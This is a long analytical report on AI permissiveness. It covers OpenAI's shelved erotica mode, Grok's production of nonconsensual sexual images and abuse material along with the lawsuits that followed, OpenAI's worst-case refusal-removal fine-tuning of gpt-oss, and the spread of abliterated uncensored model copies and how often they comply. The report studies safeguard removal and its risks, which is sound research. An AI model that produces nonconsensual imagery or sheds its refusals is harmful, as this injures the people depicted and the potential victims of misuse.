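OpenAI's adult mode and xAI's chatbot, Grok, are permissive about adult content but still refuse some requests. OpenAI meant to keep its ban on explicit images, and Grok restricted sexual images enough that users traded ways around the restrictions.

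### OpenAI's plan for erotica

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, and said the change would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. The technology site Parameter reports that OpenAI first scheduled the feature for December 2025. It would have allowed erotic text but not explicit images, audio or video.

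When people criticised OpenAI's plan for an adult mode, Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). This is a good argument for allowing written erotic fiction, since an adult can read a story about invented characters without involving anyone else. It is weaker if the reader is a child or becomes dependent on the chatbot.

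OpenAI probably had a commercial motive too. An observer quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that the company, despite its talk of transforming the economy, was still operating "somewhat like a social media company". Grok already had a "Spicy" mode, so adults who wanted this material could go elsewhere. Neither point proves that revenue or competition drove the decision.

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. On 26 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed this, according to TechSpot. In early September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, as the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

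### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) adds that the company was concerned about the lack of hard data on these effects. Without that data, OpenAI would have been testing the effects on its own customers, though the lack of data doesn't show that erotic chat is harmful.

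Employees, advisers and investors had also objected. One adviser warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). The danger is that a lonely user becomes attached to a chatbot, which then encourages the user's worst ideas. Even a model that refused to discuss methods of suicide could do some of this damage by being affectionate and agreeable.

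Adult mode also required staff time, and OpenAI was concentrating on its main products because of competition from Anthropic and Google. It gave the same reason for closing its video app, Sora. Competition is usually a reason to refuse less, but here it seems to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because OpenAI's most important rivals were not competing to sell erotica.

It is hard to tell which reason mattered most. OpenAI's closure of Sora suggests that it might have shelved adult mode even if nobody had objected. But if OpenAI had only been short of staff, it could have set a later release date, and it did not.

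### Checking a user's age

A developer that sells a permissive security model has to find out what customers do for a living and whose systems they are allowed to attack. A developer that offers erotica mainly needs to know whether its users are adults, but it has to check far more people, most of whom would resent a long application.

The investor Mark Cuban predicted that the plan would "backfire. Hard" (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). He argued that parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters, no matter how the company described them.

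They might worry because even an accurate age check can let through many children on a large service. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people under 18 use a chatbot and its age check wrongly classes 5 percent of them as adults. Then 500,000 children can get erotica. A stricter check might reduce the error to 1 percent, or 100,000 children, but it would probably class more adults as children, and those adults would have to prove their age or put up with the refusals.

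OpenAI has since used age detection to add restrictions. In August 2026 it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). In October, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the product and found that some of the promised guardrails were not working, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). An adult mode would need both the age check and the teenage version to work, because correctly identifying a 15-year-old offers little protection if the restrictions then fail.

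### How Grok became more permissive

xAI marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. In July 2025, it added animated companions, including a flirtatious character called Ani. In December, it gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to Virginia's lawsuit against Musk's companies, which AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes.

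Grok is also built into X, Musk's social network. A user could ask Grok in a few words to undress someone in a photograph, then share the result on the same site. By January, people had done this so often that it caused an international backlash.

At least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), which cites the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The total including adults must have been considerably higher, since Virginia says the sexualised content on X was "primarily of women".

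Virginia also quotes Grok's published system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. As xAI's opponent in court, Virginia has a strong incentive to quote the worst lines. But if the quotations are accurate, xAI made Grok more permissive partly through a few sentences in the system prompt, which it could have changed without retraining the model.

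xAI had few people to notice the problem. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. One estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

### What xAI restricted and what remained

After Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. A paywall makes users easier to identify and probably deters some of them. But it doesn't protect anyone from users who pay, and Virginia argues that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable".

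In January, X also announced measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Ofcom, the British media regulator, called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Virginia says that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. In June, an investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

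In the most damaging test, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). xAI cannot defend this by saying the requests were ambiguous, because the users had stated the fact that made them abusive. OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly make that defence about malware, since an attacker and a defender may send the same request.

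xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, acts against accounts and notifies the police.

### Regulators and courts

No regulator or court had made a final decision in the main cases by early December 2026.

| Who is acting | Against whom | What is at issue | Possible result |
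|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, since 12 January | X | Illegal content on the network, including intimate images and child abuse material | A fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| European Commission, since 26 January | X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Penalties under the Digital Services Act |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | xAI | Sexualised images and an abusive video of her | An order to build permanent safeguards into Grok |
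| Virginia and Oregon, since 23 November | Several Musk companies | Weak safeguards and misleading statements about them | In Virginia, $2,500 for each wilful violation |

In Britain, whether online safety law covers an AI model can depend on how the company packages it. The law firm Katten explains that the law treats AI images shared on a social network like any other user's post. A chatbot can fall outside the law if users can't interact with each other through it, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI, which made the model, was outside the jurisdiction of its investigation, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom could still pursue the social network where people shared the pictures.

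Ofcom also discovered that users who had not verified their age could access some age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making findings on it, to concentrate on illegal content. An age check would not have solved the problem of illegal content, since a verified adult can also upload a stranger's photograph.

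The European Commission opened its case with *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The act requires large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The reports are of little use to a regulator if X can leave out a chatbot built into its own platform.

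Asato, who had campaigned against AI pornography, is testing whether British privacy law applies to a model's outputs, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Her case also tests whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). A victory would matter to other developers because it could force a developer to add safeguards as well as delete the images already made.

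Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection law. Part of Virginia's case concerns the companies' public statements, including those made in January about their new limits. A developer that openly sells a permissive product might avoid that charge, though not necessarily the others.

xAI has meanwhile sued some of its users. Its first case was against a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, and it had brought at least three such cases by late November. The people who asked for these images are clearly responsible for them. But that doesn't excuse a developer that could have refused, and three lawsuits are a small response to tens of thousands of images.

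### Europe's ban on nudification

On 2 December the European Union began banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The penalty is up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

The EU ban affects general developers as well as the makers of specialised apps, because it covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, even if nobody designed them for that purpose (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The rules call for measures such as refusal training, classifiers and abuse detection, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). A developer can now face a large fine in Europe if its model lacks certain refusals,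 whereas the American draft rule for civilian agencies would penalise a supplier for some refusals.

Enforcement of the EU ban has started badly. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that most of the biggest nudification sites were still open in at least two EU countries. The researchers tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Nine were accessible, eight removed clothing, and six undressed the figure completely without payment. The main safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. The test took place as the ban began, so it is weak evidence of what the law will achieve in a year. For now, though, a large developer that obeys the ban will compete with small sites that don't.

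### Who gains and who pays

OpenAI gave up any revenue from adult mode and the work it had put into the feature, but avoided releasing a product that might have upset parents, schools and investors. The product could also have harmed users, particularly children who got past the age check. Because it was text-only, it would have done much less harm to people who never used ChatGPT than a feature that generated images. Someone could still have used it to write erotica about a real person, but a story is less likely than a photograph to be taken as evidence that something happened.

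With Grok, the person who pays for an image is usually not the person it harms. Grok is therefore a poor example of adult autonomy, because the adult who wants the image can't consent for the woman in it. Her distress also doesn't reduce the developer's revenue unless a court or regulator makes the company pay.

A company could lose advertisers, payment services or access to app stores before a court reaches a final judgment. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make advertisers and payment providers withdraw from a platform. The European Commission has sent questions to Apple's and Google's app stores about nudification apps. A company that depends on all of these businesses has more to lose from an explicit image tool than a small website does. This may be one reason OpenAI excluded images from its adult mode plan from the beginning.

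### Did permissiveness pay?

No public evidence shows that Grok's permissive settings raised its usage or income. Virginia alleges that xAI removed safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, which is a plausible motive but doesn't establish how the change affected usage. The estimate of 83.5 million monthly users covers the last quarter of 2025, but the image tools weren't available to all users until December. Many of those people may have used Grok simply because it was built into X.

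French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to increase X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If so, xAI's owners could have profited from the attention even if few people subscribed, but the prosecutors' suspicion about his motive isn't evidence that the controversy did increase X's value.

A better test would compare subscriptions just before and after the January paywall, and again after X limited the editing of real people's pictures. Even then, demand for sexual images would be hard to separate from curiosity about a product in the news.

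OpenAI never launched adult mode, so there are no sales to examine. Its decision suggests it expected the feature to earn less than other projects its staff could work on, or too little to justify the risk. Studies of ordinary chatbots show that people dislike refusals and sometimes leave after one, but the studies don't show how many people would pay for erotica.

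## Open weights: how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

A company can shelve an adult mode or tighten an image tool after complaints, but it can't take back a model once it has published the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says the developer permanently loses control over who uses the model. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes that the developer also can't see what users ask.

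Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can easily remove its refusals. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers made the kind of harmful version they expected an attacker to make.

### Building the worst version first

Developers of open-weight models had often estimated a model's danger by counting how many unsafe requests it refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this count describes only the version the developer releases. Their team at OpenAI retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They trained one version only to stop refusing, and gave others extra training in one of the two fields as well.

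The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, and who could retrain a good model but not build one from scratch. OpenAI never released the harmful versions of gpt-oss.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions that the tests had to answer. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This concerns marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other available tools.

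### What the tests found

The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a leading OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
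| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Solving problems in real laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

On the long-answer test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent, so the refusals had hidden a great deal of ability. But the retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had written training examples for that skill.

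SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because the researchers retrained only their own model. An attacker could retrain DeepSeek or Kimi too. At least one other open model scored as well or nearly as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser on most of the biology tests.

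OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training. This made no visible difference to the model's biology scores, so it was a much weaker measure than the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused the tests. Extra training raised its score on professional hacking puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to link many steps into one attack, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and giving up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

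OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small and wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method while there was still time to change it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

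METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement and could suggest only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold itself. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it would not share them or its reasoning. This matters because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one about mistakes in protocols. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but not how close either model came to the High threshold.

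### How far open models are behind now

The cybersecurity results became outdated fastest. gpt-oss was held back by general weaknesses, such as giving up too early, and developers have since worked hard to make models better at long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its closed model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. Showing that an open model is weaker than o3 would now be very little help in judging how it compares with the best closed models.

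Open models have improved too. In July 2026 AISI reported tests of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used to read its attack logs. One test, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 did not finish the attack, but it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

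Several groups have tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a public closed model first reached that score. The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity and found a longer gap for GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

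| What the test measures | Date in 2026 | Open model | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability | 3 December | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability | January to May | Best available | Four months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Four to seven months | AISI |
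| Cybersecurity | October | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months | Barry |

The gap keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could test, so the gap with the labs' unreleased models is probably larger.

An average can also hide big differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) published scores for its own open model, Ergo, and its rivals. On one coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On a set of very long tasks that Amazon keeps private, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable scored 72.6. A serious cyberattack is more like the long tasks, which may be why the gap in cybersecurity looks wider. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity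 than the strongest closed American models.

Open models are still only six or seven months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, an open model about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April, is due about now. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will make the same jump in capability that Mythos Preview did.

### How developers test open models in 2026

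Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, tested its Inkling models much as OpenAI had tested gpt-oss. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a retraining study to find the worst that the models could do, and checks by four outside organisations. For example, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

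Thinking Machines treated a finding of no new dangerous ability as "important but not sufficient". Because Inkling handles images and sound and is easy to customise, the company also asked whether the model would make an existing ability easier to use. OpenAI's study had relied on test scores alone. But Thinking Machines has not yet published what evidence would lead it to withhold a model, so outsiders have the same difficulty METR had with OpenAI's thresholds.

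Some tests come too late to affect a release. AISI planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 once the weights were public. The results can still help defenders prepare. The White House's voluntary scheme to review some closed models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open ones so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Washington also debated a ban on open weights but decided against it (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

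### Does another open model add any harm?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on a substitution argument. Written out, it is:

- People who want to do harm can already get an open model that is equally good at the task.
- They can obtain, run and alter it just as easily.
- The new model will not attract people who would have left the old one alone.
- Small increases from one release to the next do not add up to a large one.
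- So another release adds little harm.

**Equal ability.** The gpt-oss study supports this premise fairly well. The main exception is troubleshooting laboratory procedures, which a novice might need help with and where gpt-oss clearly beat other open models. A hosted model such as o3 is a poor substitute for an open one, even if it is more capable, because its developer can block the request and close the account. The o3 results therefore help to show whether gpt-oss was dangerous, but not whether an attacker already had something as good.

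Two models can have the same score and need very different computers. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a general index, and the best that runs on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. A small model that matched the large ones would make their abilities available on far more computers, even if it didn't beat the highest score. Sam Altman advertised gpt-oss as a model that people could run on their own computer or, in the smaller size, on a phone. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could affect the risk and that they did not account for it.

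A famous American company can reach people who have never heard of Kimi, or whose employers forbid Chinese models, so its open model may not have the same users as existing ones. Most of these additional users will be honest, so they increase the benefits of a release as well as the harm. A committed criminal will probably use whatever works best. Nobody seems to have measured how many people start misusing models because of a new release.

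The weakest premise is that open releases have no cumulative effect, and the OpenAI researchers warned against relying on it. A series of releases could raise dangerous abilities to High or beyond, even if no single release made a clear leap.

A small example with invented figures shows how much the premises matter. In it, 1,000 people try to commit a certain crime each year with the help of open models, and 20 percent succeed.

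| The new model is... | People who try | Success rate | Crimes | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every way | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 0 |
| Slightly more capable | 1,000 | 22% | 220 | 20 |
| Equally capable but easier to run | 1,200 | 20% | 240 | 40 |
| Slightly more capable and easier to run | 1,200 | 22% | 264 | 64 |

In this example, a developer that compared only test scores would expect 20 extra crimes and get 64.

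Suppose the number of people who try stays at 1,000, and ten companies each publish a model two points better than the last. Each company can truthfully say it added only 20 crimes a year, but together they have doubled the total from 200 to 400.

If a rival was going to publish an equally good model four months later, the first company is responsible only for the crimes in those four months, or about seven of those 20 a year. This is a fair defense of one release, but the rival can make the same excuse by pointing to the next developer.

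The remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed threshold as well as with the latest competing model. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to provide that fixed comparison, which is a good reason to publish it.

### Saxe's case for releasing more

The example includes crimes but not the attacks that defenders prevent with the same model. In July 2026 Saxe argued that, in computer security, defenders could gain more than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before anyone else sees it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so they have less reason to change methods. Criminals have had AI tools for writing deceptive messages for several years, and Saxe sees no sign that the tools have transformed their work.

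Much of this supports giving more people monitored access to strong hosted models. For open weights, Saxe argues separately that if American companies stop publishing competitive models, businesses elsewhere will build on Chinese ones, which will then be running commands on their servers. Saxe compares this to a world in which the Chinese government controlled Windows and nobody could inspect it, and considers it a much greater danger than American open models helping attackers.

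The dependence is already visible in some places. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, and heavy use of a model is not evidence that anyone has tampered with it.

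The best reply is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Saxe's own list of what defenders should fix somewhat supports this. It includes administration pages open to the internet, logins without a second check, and old software with known flaws. Organisations have known for years how to fix all of these without AI. A better model will find a hospital's flaws sooner, but somebody still has to install the repairs, and attackers can act in the meantime.

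The delay before open models catch up is therefore useful, because companies can use the best closed models to repair their systems in the meantime. Saxe is right that nobody can permanently stop these abilities from spreading, but a few months may still matter a great deal to the people doing the repairs.

The argument about China also justifies less than Saxe wants. An American open model about as good as the best Chinese one would give customers an alternative and give attackers little they lack. A far better model would help attackers more, and customers would not need it to avoid depending on China. Amazon's Ergo is close to the first kind. By Amazon's own figures, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on eight of nine public tests.

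### Why companies give weights away

According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" and expected far more good than bad to come of it. Altman also said that gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, a smaller model in the same generation as o3. OpenAI could therefore widen access without giving away its best product.

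Customers have more practical reasons to want open weights. Amazon says they want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data, and *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) adds that they asked for one from an American supplier. A company that holds the weights also doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or retire the model, and the Pentagon wanted much the same assurance from Anthropic.

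A developer can give away a model and charge for a related product or service. Amazon rents out computing power and designed Ergo alongside one of its own chips. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's weights are free to download and that customers can also adapt the model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' customisation service.

Free models can hurt competitors too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that good, cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity, with disastrous effects on the leading laboratories' profit margins. A company that earns its money from cloud computing might welcome that, but one that sells access to the best model would not, and it has the most to lose by publishing its own. These commercial interests may be as good an explanation for the pattern of open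 releases as any difference in attitudes to safety.

Publishing also helps rivals directly. Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. This may be why companies seldom release everything. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for the training data.

### Publishing the base model as well

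Some developers also publish the base model. The Allen Institute for AI does so for research, and companies can use a base model to train their own assistants without first undoing another developer's choices about tone and refusals.

OpenAI published gpt-oss only as a finished assistant. Ordinary users would find a base model hard to use, so OpenAI didn't need to publish one to reach them. A base model would also have given rivals a cleaner starting point for their own products, and its stray outputs could have embarrassed the company.

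Safety is a weaker reason to withhold a base model than it seems, because most attackers would probably prefer to start from the finished assistant, which follows instructions better. Withholding the base model protects more if the developer has filtered dangerous material out of the later stages of training but not the first. If the filtering covers every stage, as in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the base model lacks the material too.

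### Why not publish an official version without refusals?

OpenAI already had a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and it knew that outsiders would soon make their own. The case for releasing OpenAI's version is again the substitution argument, which fails here mainly because that version would have been better than the outsiders' versions and easier to get.

Wallace and colleagues brought refusals close to zero while keeping the model's general ability. Copies modified by outsiders vary in quality, and some lose accuracy or become erratic. An official version without refusals would be available on the first day, and people would trust it because of OpenAI's name. These advantages would help security researchers, but also criminals who didn't know which copy to choose.

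Most people who download a model presumably never alter it. A school that builds a homework helper on gpt-oss gets the model's refusals without having to think about them. If OpenAI also released a version that does not refuse, some schools and small companies would choose it because it produced fewer complaints. Thinking Machines had outside testers check how Inkling responds to users who mention suicide or eating disorders. Those users are not trying to get around safeguards, so a model that refuses by default can protect them even though a determined attacker can remove the refusals.

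The developer is also protecting itself by withholding a version that does not refuse. If someone commits a crime with an altered copy, the company can say that a stranger removed its safeguards. It could not say that if it had released the version without safeguards itself. Courts and newspapers may treat the two cases very differently, even though the harm to the victim is the same. The company would also have earned little from releasing that version, because the weights are free.

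When a developer withholds its refusal-free version of a model, outside researchers must rely on copies made by strangers. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers direct access to a model's internals before a full release, and a developer could offer them its own refusal-free version on the same terms.

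## Uncensored copies made by third parties

If a developer publishes a model's weights but no version without refusals, other people usually make one. Most of them are individuals who upload their uncensored copies to Hugging Face, where anyone can download them for free. A few companies have recently started selling online access to such copies, so customers don't need a powerful computer.

### Counting the copies

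In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for 18 terms that suggest missing safeguards, such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". After excluding image generators and other programs that don't write text, Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) as of 9 September 2025. These were about 0.4 percent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had at least 43 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model.

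These figures are rough because one person may download the same file many times, and the search terms included "roleplay", which probably caught some storytelling models that still refuse many requests.

The repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts, but five accounts had 60.6 percent of the recorded downloads and 20 had 85.8 percent. The busiest account, apparently run by one person, hosted 1,593 repositories. Much of this work is repackaging, and more than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for home computers. The most common model size was about 8 billion weights, which fits on a mid-range graphics card.

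Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a different method and counted 11,598 uncensored models. They traced how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, then used a program to infer from each model's ancestors and training data whether it lacked safeguards. All 84 models in a random sample they checked were uncensored. But only 548 of the total were abliterated, and about three quarters were compressed versions of other models. The total also includes base models that nobody had altered.

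In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. If compressed versions are as common among these as in the earlier count, the 6,000 entries represent far fewer distinct models. But repackaging alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise. New tools had also made abliteration much easier, including Heretic, which automates the process and had become more popular since February.

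### How often the copies comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 harmful requests, covering subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. Sokhansanj chose the altered models from different families, favouring large, recent ones that could still run on a single machine. GPT-5 judged the answers. On a sample of 300, its verdicts on whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7 percent of the time.

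The altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size means little. Five unaltered models were tested, and without one DeepSeek model that complied 39 percent of the time, their average would be about 14 percent. Most of the altered models also had no unaltered counterpart in the test, so the study mainly compares two groups of models rather than each copy with its original.

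The uncensored models still failed to comply a fifth of the time, mostly by refusing. They complied least often with requests for biased material, perhaps because their makers had focused on removing other kinds of refusal. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

The score counts partial as well as full compliance. It measures willingness more than competence, so a fluent answer with factual errors would still count.

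### Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, is named after the technique. In September 2026 it began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes its slogan, AI that "doesn't say no", and suggests it is aimed at developers annoyed by refusals, especially Anthropic's.

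The company's homepage, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers the service to security testers, machine-learning researchers, defence contractors and teams that moderate online content. Moderators have a real need for it, since they might use it to write training examples for a classifier, as laboratories do with their helpful-only models.

Abliteration says it removed only GLM-5.3's refusal mechanism, so the model's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged". Experiments on other models make this claim roughly believable for short tests, but less so for truthfulness and behaviour. Because GLM-5.3 is Chinese, a buyer would also be wise to check whether it gives answers that favour the Chinese Communist Party, as the abliterated Qwen model did.

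The company's page *abliterated-model* reports that an earlier model refused three of 100 harmful requests and scored 73.1 on a graduate-level science test. The page doesn't give the original model's score, so customers can't tell how much the alteration reduced performance.

A spokesperson for Abliteration told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't make images or video. The company can enforce such limits because it runs the models itself.

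Customers can add their own rules with a product called Policy Gateway, which can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or pass it to a person. A separate program is a sensible way to control a model that may ignore instructions to refuse. A bank could use Policy Gateway to stop its staff from misusing the model, but the product can't stop a customer who intends harm, because that customer writes the rules.

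OpenAI and Anthropic deal with dishonest customers by checking applicants and, in most cases, keeping records:

| | GPT-6 Cyber | Mythos 5.2 | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Organisations that OpenAI approves | Organisations and individuals that Anthropic approves | Customers who sign up online |
| Who sets most of the limits | OpenAI | Anthropic | The customer |
| Prompts and answers | Customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep none | Anthropic keeps them by default, with some exemptions | The company keeps none by default |
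| Price per million tokens | $20 input, $100 output | $8 input, $40 output | About $5 for an earlier model |

Abliteration hosts its models, so it could monitor their use much as OpenAI does. But it keeps no prompts, which gives up most of that ability and gives customers nearly as much privacy as they would have running a downloaded copy. This privacy appeals to honest security firms as well as to criminals.

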